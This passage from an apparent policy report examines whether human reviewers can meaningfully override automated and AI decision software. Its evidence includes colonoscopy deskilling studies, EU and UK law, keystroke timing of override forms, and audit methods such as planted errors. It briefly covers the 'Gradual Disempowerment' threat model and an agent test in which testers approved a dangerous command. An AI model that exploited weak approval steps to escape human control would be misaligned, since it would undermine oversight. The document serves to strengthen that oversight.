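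*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that the centres introduced the software in late 2021 as part of a trial, and that from then on the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software's introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience.

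| Examinations without AI | Before the software arrived | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 795 | 648 |
| Share that found an adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Examinations that found cancer | 6 | 8 |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The number of adenomas found per examination also fell, but that could be due to chance. Doctors found advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, about as often as before. The study included only about 90 of these, so a moderate change could have gone unnoticed.

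The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so another change that winter may explain the result. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. Doctors may have been tired or in a hurry. Withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back, would help test this explanation, but Zhou notes that the study didn't report it.

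The share of patients who were women also dropped from 62 to 55 per cent. Doctors find adenomas more often in men, so this change alone should have raised the detection rate. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for several such differences between patients and still found lower odds of detection after the software arrived. Zhou thinks other differences probably remain, and says it isn't clear whether all the later patients without AI had been randomly assigned to that group.

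Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. They may have changed their habits instead. An eye-tracking study that Zhou cites found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used this kind of software. A doctor used to waiting for a marker might search less actively even in an examination without them. Nobody has shown that this habit carries over, but if it does, it may be quicker to reverse than a real loss of skill.

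Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues proposed a more favourable interpretation in a 2025 letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They suggested that doctors who leave part of a task to reliable software may pay more attention to other parts, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They argued that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the software fails or misleads them. They recommended measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling periods of work with the software off. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that better trials need to establish whether the effect is real.

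If the effect is real, it also makes the benefits of AI harder to measure. A pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials, which Zhou cites, found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without it. If the doctors' unaided detection rate had already fallen by 6 percentage points, from 42.7 per cent, then AI would have improved on their original rate by only 2 points instead of 8. Budzyń and colleagues raised this possibility, but Zhou considers it difficult to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

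On those numbers, a hospital that switched the software off would still lose 8 points at first, because its doctors now depend on it. Reliance on the software would have caused most of that loss, but a manager who compared examinations with and without AI would see a strong case for keeping it.

### Results from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, tested whether the effect remains after doctors stop using AI. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often an examination found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall, including an adenoma) of at least 5 millimetres, because this did not require waiting for laboratory results.

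| Share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After it was removed, neither group differed clearly from its starting point. The rise from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent in the first row mostly disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctors performed the examinations, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer in the last phase.

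The trial can't rule out a decline somewhat smaller than the Polish one. After the software was removed, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times the original odds, but the margin of error reaches down to 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28 to 23 per cent in the chance of finding one. Among the less experienced doctors, ordinary learning may have hidden a loss, since their first and last phases were on average 17 months apart. The count also leaves out small polyps, which doctors may be most likely to miss if they search less thoroughly.

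The two studies also tested different situations. By the last phase, the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors used it in some examinations and not in others. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may disappear some time after doctors stop using the software. That would be good news for a hospital that wants to leave its vendor, but less so for people who use software every day and are supposed to notice its errors, because they never get the break in which their habits might recover.

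A three-year study in Japan by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection without AI did not decline after the software was introduced. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. But doctors also improve with three years of practice, so it is hard to tell whether they would have improved more without AI.

A letter about the same study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests that the software draws doctors' attention to tiny growths and away from dangerous ones. Examinations without AI found more of the larger adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The study was observational, so undetected differences between the patients might explain these results instead. If the letter is right, the harm comes from using the software and would stop when doctors turned it off.

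*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The decline in unaided performance measured in that study has several possible causes, and two later studies found no decline.

Reliance on software can grow even when skill doesn't fade, as happened in experiments Spatola summarises in which software gave direct answers. His article doesn't report how large this effect was or how long it took to develop, so it doesn't show what happens over years of work. Spatola recommends testing whether staff can still detect failures after repeated use, and an organisation could use such a test to check its own reviewers.

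### When the staff and procedures are gone

Even if reviewers keep their skills, staffing limits how many outputs they have time to override. Suppose an office of 10 clerks decides 200 cases a day by hand, at 24 minutes per case. With software, checking and accepting a result takes 6 minutes, while overriding it means doing the whole case by hand. The office keeps 4 clerks, who now handle 50 cases each. Accepting every result would take each clerk 300 of the 480 minutes in a workday. Each override takes 18 minutes longer than accepting, so the remaining 180 minutes allow each clerk at most 10 overrides, or 40 of the office's 200 daily cases.

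If it then cuts one more clerk, the other three each have about 67 cases and only 80 minutes to spare. Together they can override 13 cases a day, two thirds fewer than before, although the staff shrank by only a quarter and nobody changed the software or the rules. If the software failed, the three clerks could decide 60 cases a day by hand, and leaving the vendor would mean hiring seven people.

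These numbers are made up, but an office can work out its own limit from its staffing and the time each task takes. An organisation can also reach this position without dismissing anyone if its workload grows faster than its staff, as happened at the software company where pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half.

Software is easiest to abandon before an organisation has adapted to it. Zhou's endoscopy unit at Stanford tried an AI system for three months. Doctors found adenomas in 40.1 per cent of examinations with it and 41.8 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance, and the unit stopped using it. The unit already monitored each doctor's detection rate and withdrawal time, so it could judge the software against its own records.

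Hospitals have more experience with losing software unexpectedly, because their electronic records sometimes fail. *Implications of electronic health record downtime* (Larsen, Fong and colleagues, 2018) examined safety reports that American hospital staff had filed about such failures. In nearly half of the reports, staff hadn't followed a backup procedure or didn't have one. The reports show that a hospital can have a paper procedure that its staff no longer manage to use, but not how often outages go badly, because people mostly file reports when something has gone wrong.

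Evidence on AI services is thinner. In April 2023, ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority objected to it. An early analysis by David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Their later analysis, which covered many more programmers, found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones got less routine work done. ChatGPT was only a few months old at the time, and people could get around the block, so the episode is weak evidence about organisations that have relied on AI for years.

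### What the EU Data Act changes

The European Union has tried to reduce the obstacles to switching that vendors control. Its Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, covers cloud services, including software used over the internet. Customers who want to leave have to give at most two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if 30 days aren't technically feasible, and it must let customers take their data with them. Providers may charge no more for switching than it costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge for it at all.

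This ban doesn't cover penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. Providers can also keep their trade secrets, so a customer would probably get its case records and the scores, but not the model that produced them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed lighter duties under some older contracts, including those for custom-made services.

The law doesn't remove the cost of retraining staff or rebuilding procedures. Suppose the $60,000 switching cost from the earlier example consists of $15,000 in charges for moving data and $45,000 for training and reorganisation. Without the charges, leaving costs $45,000, which is still more than the $37,900 that the better system is worth. The office stays, but its vendor has less room to neglect it, because the office would now gain by leaving if the rival's system were better by more than about $11,900 a year, instead of $15,800.

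### From one office to a whole society

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extend this reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they can't function without people. Companies need workers, and states need taxpayers and officials. If AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Competition makes it hard for any one company or country to hold back from adopting AI, and people who lose influence in one area find it harder to keep it in others. For example, companies that no longer need workers could still use their wealth to shape the law. The argument doesn't require any AI system to seek power.

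This account is an extrapolation, and the evidence covers only its early stages. Researchers have measured how recommendations change decisions in courts and hospitals, and how one company's human review failed to keep up with its output. The Polish study may have measured a loss of unaided performance. Economic theory implies that locked-in organisations have less power to demand better overrides, but nobody has tested this for this kind of software. The claim that institutions will neglect people once they no longer need them depends on a view of politics and history that experiments on reviewers can't confirm.

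One objection is that AI systems that reliably follow their users' instructions could help people defend their interests, for instance by warning them that a contract or law would reduce their influence. Competition might still lead companies to ignore such warnings, but voters and governments have restricted profitable technologies before. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through the economy and controlling it to become a growing share of human work. Whether that would keep people in charge depends on how the work is set up, since three clerks who together can override only 13 of 200 results would also count as controlling the software.

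It would help to know how often organisations that have used an AI system for five or ten years drop it when it performs badly. Zhou's unit dropped its system after three months, when its doctors still had their skills and its old procedures were still in place.

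## Legal standards and the inspection of interfaces

Zhou's endoscopy unit could judge its software because it already tracked each doctor's results. Someone inspecting another organisation's software usually lacks such records and must rely on the screens, the written policies and whatever the law requires of human review. European law now contains several such requirements, but none limits how much harder it may be to override the software's output than to accept it.

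### When a human review counts

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) notes that European data protection authorities agreed in 2017 that a token review doesn't exempt a decision from the rule. Article 22 therefore still applies when a reviewer approves every score without looking.

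Organisations have a strong reason to describe their reviewers as important. If the review is meaningful, Article 22 doesn't apply, and the person affected loses the rights that come with it, such as the right to demand human intervention and contest the decision. The article doesn't define a meaningful review or mention buttons, forms or time limits.

The EU Court of Justice came closer to something an auditor can measure in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the scores to banks, which decide on the loans. The court held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it, in the words of the order that Michalsons reproduces. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this conclusion rested on the referring German court's finding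 that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

The ruling therefore depends on what usually happens, and a bank employee's freedom to ignore the score doesn't settle the matter. It doesn't specify how often a bank must follow the score for the ruling to apply, or distinguish a bank that follows accurate scores after careful thought from one that never looks at anything else. The case also concerned a score that one company sold to another. If the software and the reviewer belong to the same organisation, it is more natural to ask whether the reviewer's involvement was meaningful.

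The finding about refusals covered only low scores. An auditor who uses the test should therefore measure how often reviewers follow unfavourable outputs separately from how often they follow favourable ones. The judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied followed 82 per cent of recommendations overall, but only 46 per cent of those to detain. By this measure, the overall figure greatly overstates the software's influence on decisions to detain. An overall figure could instead understate the software's influence on refusals in an office where reviewers readily accept refusals but dispute approvals.

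The Dutch regulator imposed the largest penalty so far when it fined Uber €824.99 million for automatically blocking drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers and notes that Uber has appealed. The CNIL, the French regulator, gives the reason in *Automated decisions* (2026) as a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber disputes part of this and says it never automated permanent deactivations, according to a news report carried by Euronext. Because the dispute is about whether a human took part at all, it offers little guidance on the harder case of a thin review, such as one by a hurried clerk with a difficult form.

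The same Dutch regulator also published the advice that comes closest to addressing screen design. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) began as a consultation document, and the final version followed in July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. PPC Land reports that the regulator warned that the interface and the way it presents data can help or hinder oversight, and that a decision becomes more automated the more people have to adapt to the algorithm. According to Privacy-Web, the regulator also warned that time pressure or an unclear system can change the outcome. An auditor can use this advice to justify inspecting the interface, but not to decide how many extra steps are too many.

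### The ability to override

The EU's AI Act addresses human oversight through system design. Article 14 covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and migration. According to SAIG, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation.

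The last two requirements are easy to meet formally. A reviewer can learn about automation bias from one slide and still lack the time to check the software's output. A reviewer also still has the ability to override the software when doing so takes two menus and a mandatory comment. Because the requirements vary with the risk and the context, a court might decide that a very burdensome override isn't a real ability, but no court has done so yet. The list also leaves out many of the products discussed so far, including software that recommends rents and coding agents as such.

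Article 14 does not apply yet either. It was due to take effect for most listed uses in August 2026, but the EU postponed it through a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight among the duties that the original proposal would delay. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, gives the final dates as 2 December 2027 for many of the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Until those dates, an inspector can use Article 14 as a benchmark but can't accuse anyone of breaching it.

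Britain rewrote its version of Article 22 in 2025. Part 5 of the Data (Use and Access) Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Since February 2026, organisations have had more freedom to make significant decisions this way if they provide safeguards, but stricter rules still apply to sensitive data such as health records.

The UK regulator's draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), lists what a human reviewer should do or have:

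- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system and its limits
- take account of the relevant data and factors.

A reviewer should meet these criteria in every decision about a person. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The review must come before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of it. If auto-accept puts a significant decision into effect, that decision is therefore solely automated, however carefully someone chose the limits. Bulk acceptance is doubtful for the same reason, unless the reviewer examined each case first.

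But the criteria don't cover how much effort it takes to disagree with the software. In one of the draft's examples, a clocking-in system flags a worker who is often late, and a manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement. The example omits how long the manager spent on the review and whether deciding against a warning would have meant extra paperwork. Two companies could both match the example and give their managers very different amounts of real authority.

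The regulator had paid more attention to this before. Data Protection Report (2019), a legal blog, summarised the ICO's view that reviewers must be confident nobody will penalise them for overriding the system, and that monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with it and can't show they assessed its outputs. Another older ICO post recommends designing the user interface to support human review from the start, and giving staff incentives to override the system where necessary.

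The guidance could still change. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the previous version stays available until the new one is final. The consultation closed in May, and according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* the ICO expected to finish by the summer. In November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is unlikely to take effect before 2027.

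AI agents make the regulator's task harder. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) describes the ICO's view that prompts and approval steps during an agent's work may add friction, but that organisations may need them to keep people properly informed. In Anthropic's test with hired testers, most people approved the dangerous command, which suggests that such prompts can satisfy a rule without protecting people. A regulator that asks for more approval steps should also check what share of bad actions they stop.

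### A written control and a working one

The statement "a caseworker reviews every recommendation" can be true even when the software in effect makes the decisions. An article published by the legal site Mondaq distinguishes three things that organisations call a control. The stated control is the commitment written in the policy. The operating control is whatever fulfils that commitment in practice, such as training, time, access to the file and protection from incentives that reward agreement. The third is evidence that the operating control was carried out, such as a record of what the reviewer looked at. Financial auditors have long made similar distinctions.

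People can easily mistake evidence of a control for the control itself. A log showing that somebody's account approved 400 outputs proves that the account was active, but not what was on the screen or whether the person considered saying no. A well-documented process can also be useless, because an organisation has no reason to believe the note "reviewed and agreed" if it appears in every file.

In an earlier Dutch case, Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that humans were involved in dismissing drivers, but the court looked at the facts and concluded that the reviews were only a symbolic act, as Eurofound reports. In October 2023 the court found that Uber had not complied with its decision and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties. An inspector can start with a policy that mentions review, but should then ask to see the review process carried out.

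An inspector learns most by watching a caseworker log in with her own account, open a real or copied case and override the recommendation. A vendor's demonstration is less reliable because it may use an administrator's account that skips the approval steps, or a practice version with no deadlines and nobody to notify.

### Listing every route

The inspector first lists every way an output can take effect. Besides clicking "accept", these may include a bulk button, a keyboard shortcut, an auto-accept rule, and doing nothing until a deadline passes. The inspector then lists every way to stop or change an output: rejecting it, editing it, putting it on hold, sending it to a supervisor, or reversing it afterwards. The list should cover different kinds of output, because extra steps sometimes appear only for some of them. In Allegheny County, for instance, departing from the default required a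 supervisor's approval only for the highest scores.

For each route, the inspector records:

- the clicks and other actions
- the fields that the reviewer must fill in
- the screens and documents that the reviewer must open
- the people who must approve the choice or who learn of it
- any deadline, and what happens when it passes.

These columns measure different things, so adding them into a single score would hide where the difference lies. An extra click to open a menu is trivial, but one that emails the reviewer's boss may be the only step that matters.

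The route to accepting or rejecting a recommendation ends when the decision takes effect, which may be well after the reviewer presses "submit". Caseworkers using the Home Office's immigration tool, for example, have to make further entries in other systems whether they accept or reject a recommendation. Counting only the clicks on the first screen would miss these entries, and could overstate or understate the difference in work between accepting and rejecting.

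### Timing an override

Once the routes are listed, the inspector can time them. The best method is to time several reviewers with a stopwatch, but that requires access and working software. *The Keystroke-Level Model for User Performance Time with Interactive Systems* (Card, Moran and Newell, 1980) shows how to estimate the time from a description of the screens alone. The model breaks a task into small physical and mental actions, gives each a standard time, and adds them up.

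DePaul University's *Constants and Rules for performing a GOMS Keystroke Analysis* lists 0.2 seconds for pressing a key or mouse button, 1.1 seconds for pointing with the mouse, 0.4 seconds for moving a hand between mouse and keyboard, and 1.35 seconds for mentally preparing the next step. By these figures, accepting an output by preparing, pointing and clicking takes 1.35 + 1.1 + 0.2 = 2.65 seconds.

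To override the software, a user might have to choose an option from each of two menus and write a 120-character comment.

| Action | Calculation | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Choose from the first menu | 1.35 + 1.1 + 0.2 | 2.65 |
| Choose from the second menu | 1.35 + 1.1 + 0.2 | 2.65 |
| Move a hand to the keyboard | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Type 120 characters | 120 × 0.2 | 24.00 |
| Move the hand back to the mouse | 0.4 | 0.40 |
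| Click "submit" | 1.35 + 1.1 + 0.2 | 2.65 |
| **Total** | | **32.75** |

Overriding takes about twelve times as long as accepting. Over 200 cases, accepting everything takes 9 minutes and overriding everything takes 109.

These times depend on the user and on the design of the form. Kieras (1993), in *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times*, gives 0.2 seconds per key for a skilled typist at 55 words a minute. For most users he recommends 0.28 seconds per key, and 1.2 seconds for a routine thought. Many menus take one click to open and another to choose an option, and the reviewer may also have to click into the comment box.

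| Assumption | Accept | Override | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.65 s | 32.75 s | 12 |
| Kieras's values for most users | 2.5 s | 41.9 s | 17 |
| Three extra clicks for the menus and comment box | 2.65 s | 36.65 s | 14 |
| Reviewer pastes a stock phrase with two keystrokes | 2.65 s | 9.15 s | 3.5 |

Whether staff paste their comments makes the biggest difference. If they have learned to paste "disagree, see file", the comment box hardly slows them down, but it doesn't produce useful reasons either. An inspector who sees the same comment many times in the records has probably found this workaround.

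Course notes from the University of Toronto (1997) put the model's typical error at 21 per cent of the average predicted time. Even if accepting took 21 per cent longer than predicted and overriding took 21 per cent less time, overriding would still take eight times as long as accepting. An error of this size could change which of two similar forms appears faster, but not whether clicking to accept is faster than writing a paragraph to override.

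A more serious limitation is that the model describes an experienced user who makes no mistakes. Kieras estimates that dragging a file to the trash takes an experienced user 5.9 seconds and a new user 12.6, though both make the same movements, because the new user stops to find things and check each step. A reviewer who accepts fifty outputs a day and overrides one a month is experienced at accepting but close to a beginner at overriding, so the real gap is probably wider than the one in the table.

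The model also excludes the time to decide what to write. Its mental steps cover routine thoughts such as finding a button. Kieras suggests leaving out harder thinking and assuming that the user has the answer written on a notepad. That is reasonable here because it separates the burden of the form from the difficulty of the case, but it means the 32.75 seconds apply to somebody who has already reached a conclusion and composed the comment.

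### What the seconds mean

In the effort model, the 30-second difference matters more than the twelvefold ratio. If a wrong output would waste 20 minutes of the reviewer's own time, the extra 30 seconds raises the probability of error above which overriding is worthwhile from 50 to about 51 per cent. If the reviewer bears only one minute of that harm, the threshold rises to 75 per cent. The same form may therefore be harmless in one office and a serious deterrent in another. Reporting only the ratio can also be misleading, because a faster "accept" button makes the form look worse without delaying anyone who disagrees.

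A bulk-accept button shows why both numbers are needed. It lets the reviewer accept all 200 outputs in 2.65 seconds instead of 9 minutes. If she overrides ten and accepts the rest in bulk, she spends about five and a half minutes, nearly all of it on the overrides. Yet each override adds 32.75 seconds to her day, barely more than the 30 seconds it added when she had to accept the others individually.

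The bulk-accept button mainly affects whether the reviewer looks at each case. Without it, every case at least has to appear on her screen. Judging by Tao and colleagues' experiment, that may not make her more careful, but it does affect the evidence. After a bulk acceptance, the organisation can't point to any moment when somebody considered a particular person's case, which the ICO's draft requires. According to the government's complaint, RealPage's software combined bulk acceptance with individual rejections.

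An "accept all" button would be much worse if it worked only when the reviewer had rejected nothing, as it might in some designs. Her first override would then force her to accept the other 199 outputs one by one, adding more than nine minutes to her work. An inspector who tested a single case would miss this problem, because finding it requires a realistic batch with one override in the middle.

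### Cookie banners as a precedent

Regulators have already counted steps to enforce the law on the pop-up banners that ask website visitors for permission to track them, where the legal question is simpler. European law requires consent to be a free choice, and regulators such as the French CNIL concluded that refusing must be as easy as accepting. This gives the vague standard of free choice a test that a person or a program can apply.

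For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens and colleagues (2020) wrote a program that collected the consent banners of 680 popular British websites. Half of the sites had no button to reject all tracking, and only 12.6 per cent let visitors reject everything in as few clicks as they could accept it. Fewer than one site in eight met the researchers' minimum legal conditions, which also ruled out pre-ticked boxes and treating browsing as consent.

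They then tested whether the difference mattered by showing 40 people various banners while they browsed. Moving the reject button off the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, and few people care about a cookie banner as much as a judge cares about bail, so the result is not a reason to expect a similar increase from one extra click in a courtroom or a hospital. The extra click may not be the cause, since some participants probably didn't realise they could refuse. An inspection of workplace software should therefore record whether the first screen shows how to override the software, as well as how long overriding takes.

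The French regulator also based fines on a count of clicks. At the end of 2021 it fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because their sites let visitors accept cookies with one button but made them click several times to refuse. It gave the companies three months to make refusing as simple as accepting, with a further penalty for each day of delay. A year later it fined Microsoft €60 million because its search engine, Bing, required two clicks to refuse cookies and one to accept them.

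The cookie banner precedent is hard to apply to review software for two reasons. First, anyone can inspect thousands of public banners, but a benefits office's software sits behind a login, so an inspector needs cooperation or legal powers. Second, requiring accepting and refusing to take equal effort is sensible for cookies because people can't be wrong about whether they want advertisers to track them, whereas a reviewer can be wrong about a case. An organisation may have good reason to slow down overrides that do more harm than good. It should therefore have to explain any difference in steps between accepting and overriding a recommendation, but the difference should not automatically be a breach, as it is in a cookie banner.

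### Sludge audits

Public services have a tradition of examining the friction in their procedures. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses "sludge" to mean excessive or unjustified friction, such as a form that keeps people from a benefit they are entitled to. In *Sludge Audits* (2020), he proposed that institutions regularly list these burdens and decide which to remove. Under a method from the state government of New South Wales, Australia, officials map a service from the citizen's first search for information to the final result and estimate how long each step takes. Since 1980, American federal agencies have had to estimate how many hours their forms take to complete.

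These audits usually look at applicants, but they work for employees too. They include waiting time, which a keystroke count leaves out. If an override needs a supervisor's approval, the reviewer might spend two minutes on the request and then wait two days. Kieras counts waiting only when it holds the user up, so the delay adds almost nothing to his count if the reviewer moves on to other cases. The claimant still waits two days, and a reviewer who knows this may accept a slightly wrong result to spare her the delay.

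An inspector can also ask what each step is for. If nobody has opened the mandatory comments in a year, the inspector can recommend removing the comment box. Asking who last used the information, and for what, is a better test than asking whether it might be useful, because almost any information might be.

### What a step count misses

An interface can pass every test that counts steps and still leave reviewers with little real authority. Two offices could use the same software, in which overriding a decision takes one click and adds the case to a weekly list. If one supervisor uses the list to find faults in the software and the other uses it to rank her staff, only the second office's reviewers have a reason to fear overriding the software. Polish clerks worried about having to defend their changes later, and nothing on their screens showed this.

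Targets like those STAT reported at UnitedHealth's subsidiary don't appear on a screen either. To find them, an inspector has to read performance plans, bonus schemes, training manuals and managers' messages about backlogs. The inspector also has to check workload. The Mondaq article gives the example of a reviewer who may reject any output but has to clear several hundred by the end of the day.

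Missing information is harder to spot, because a screen with little on it looks simple and quick. If the screen shows only a score and two equally large buttons, accepting and overriding take the same time, but the reviewer has no basis for choosing. The inspector should ask a reviewer what would have made her disagree in one real case, and then try to find that fact starting from her screen. If finding it takes three other systems and a phone call, that time should be counted as part of the override, since a reviewer who simply accepts never needs them.

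Interviews can reveal the rest, provided that managers aren't in the room. Questions about specific events work better than asking whether staff feel free to override the software, because most will say yes. The inspector can ask when they last changed a result, who contacted them about it, and whether they ever disagreed with a result but let it go. Staff may forget, or blame the software for their own habits, so the inspector needs to compare their answers with documents. If a policy protects staff from being penalized for reasonable overrides, the inspector can ask for the last five that turned out badly and find out what happened to the people who made them.

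## Testing reviewers with logs, planted errors and changed defaults

Inspecting screens and policies can show that overriding is hard, but not how many wrong outputs get through as a result. Organisations often point to their override rate, which can't answer the question on its own. Say the software is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and reviewers override a share *H* of its wrong outputs and a share *F* of its right ones. The override rate is then

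*eH* + (1 − *e*)*F*.

An auditor can't tell how well reviewers catch errors just from how often they change the software's outputs. The auditor also has to find out which outputs were wrong. If reviewers change 2.9 per cent of outputs, the software may err in 2.9 per cent of cases, with reviewers catching every error and changing nothing else. Or it may err in 5 per cent of cases, with reviewers catching a fifth of the errors but also changing 2 per cent of the correct outputs. The reviewers may even be changing outputs at random.

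### Reading the logs

Logs are still the best place to start because most systems already keep them and they cover ordinary work. They are more useful when the auditor breaks down the override rate.

If an office assigns cases at random, all reviewers should see about the same share of wrong outputs. If one reviewer overrides 2 per cent and another 12 per cent, the two would treat at least 10 cases in 100 differently, so at least one of them is getting some of those cases wrong, though the log doesn't show which. Small differences may be luck, since a reviewer whose usual rate is 3 per cent can easily record anything from 2 to 11 overrides in 200 cases.

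Breaking down override rates by type of case helps most where the software has a known weakness. For example, its error rate, estimated from appeals, might be 2 per cent for claims from employees and 12 per cent for claims from the self-employed. Reviewers who examine the claims should override it much more often for the self-employed. If they override 3 per cent in both groups, they probably aren't examining the claims, can't see the relevant facts or find objecting too burdensome. A past software fault allows a similar comparison, as in Allegheny County, where staff departed from the risk scores more often when the scores were wrong.

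Time per decision limits how much a reviewer can have read, because nobody can read a ten-page file in four seconds. But a long time is weak evidence that she read the file, since she may have left it open while doing something else, and a short time can mislead if she had already read it in another program. Recording which documents she opened is better. Lijo had an AI model check briefs that each contained one planted error. It caught none of the errors when it could look up no figures, 32 per cent with one lookup, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every line. People may search differently, but a person who opens none of the sources can't compare the output with them either.

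When the software outputs a number, the auditor should also measure how far the final decision is from it, because the cutoff between accepting and overriding is arbitrary, as the competing acceptance rates for RealPage's software showed. If reviewers nearly always change the number in the same direction, either they or the software may have a consistent bias. If the screen asks for the reviewer's own estimate first, the log can show how far the software moved her. For example, a caseworker who would have granted 20 hours of home care a week but settles on 14 after seeing a recommendation of 12 has moved three quarters of the way to the software's number.

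People may accept most outputs and still choose carefully. *OmniScribble* (Trinh, To and Le, 2026) tested a program that animates drawings. Its AI first proposes which strokes belong to which object, then how each object should move, and the user can accept each proposal, repair it by hand or ask for a new one. Eight people, most of them university students, immediately accepted 27 of 32 proposals (15 of the 16 about objects and 12 of the 16 about movement). In interviews, they said they repaired small mistakes by hand, asked for a new version if the whole movement was wrong, and left minor deviations alone if correcting them would achieve little.

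The study is tiny, and the difference between 15 and 12 could easily be chance. It also didn't measure whether the accepted proposals were good. But it shows why an acceptance rate of 84 per cent isn't proof of carelessness. The log also gives a rough idea of how much time overriding takes: users spent a median of 37 seconds on movement proposals they accepted immediately and 93 seconds on those they repaired or regenerated. Some users therefore probably accepted small flaws to save time, which matters less here than in a benefits office because they were only animating a sketch.

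### Planting errors without doing harm

Experts can find wrong outputs by deciding a random sample of cases again. But if the software errs in 2 per cent of cases, they will find only about 20 errors in 1,000 repeated decisions. An auditor who plants errors gets more of them with less work and knows the right answers in advance.

Airports have tested baggage screeners with planted threats for at least two decades. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Airports typically do this for 1 to 4 per cent of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns at once whether the system had projected one. If it had, the screener has to examine the same bag again without the projection,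 in case it also contains a real weapon.

An office can test a reviewer with a planted error by changing only the output she sees. The system keeps the software's real output and blocks any letter, payment or database entry that would result from the planted one. After she decides, the screen reveals the test and shows the real output, and she decides the case again on that basis. The auditor should leave out urgent cases, where even a short delay could hurt someone. Using copies of closed cases is even safer, although reviewers may recognise them.

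Reviewers must also be able to detect the error from the information they have. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts with teaching experience rated 12 educational videos on ten qualities. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, and could change their own ratings. The researchers had altered 34 of the AI's 120 scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They dropped 8 of these from the analysis because the experts didn't clearly agree on the right score or would have needed knowledge from outside the video.

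The experts disagreed with the remaining planted scores 44 per cent of the time, and with scores that were about right 10 per cent of the time. They noticed 29 per cent of two-point errors and 55 per cent of four-point errors. A catch rate therefore depends on how obvious the planted errors are, and an auditor who reports a catch rate should also describe the errors.

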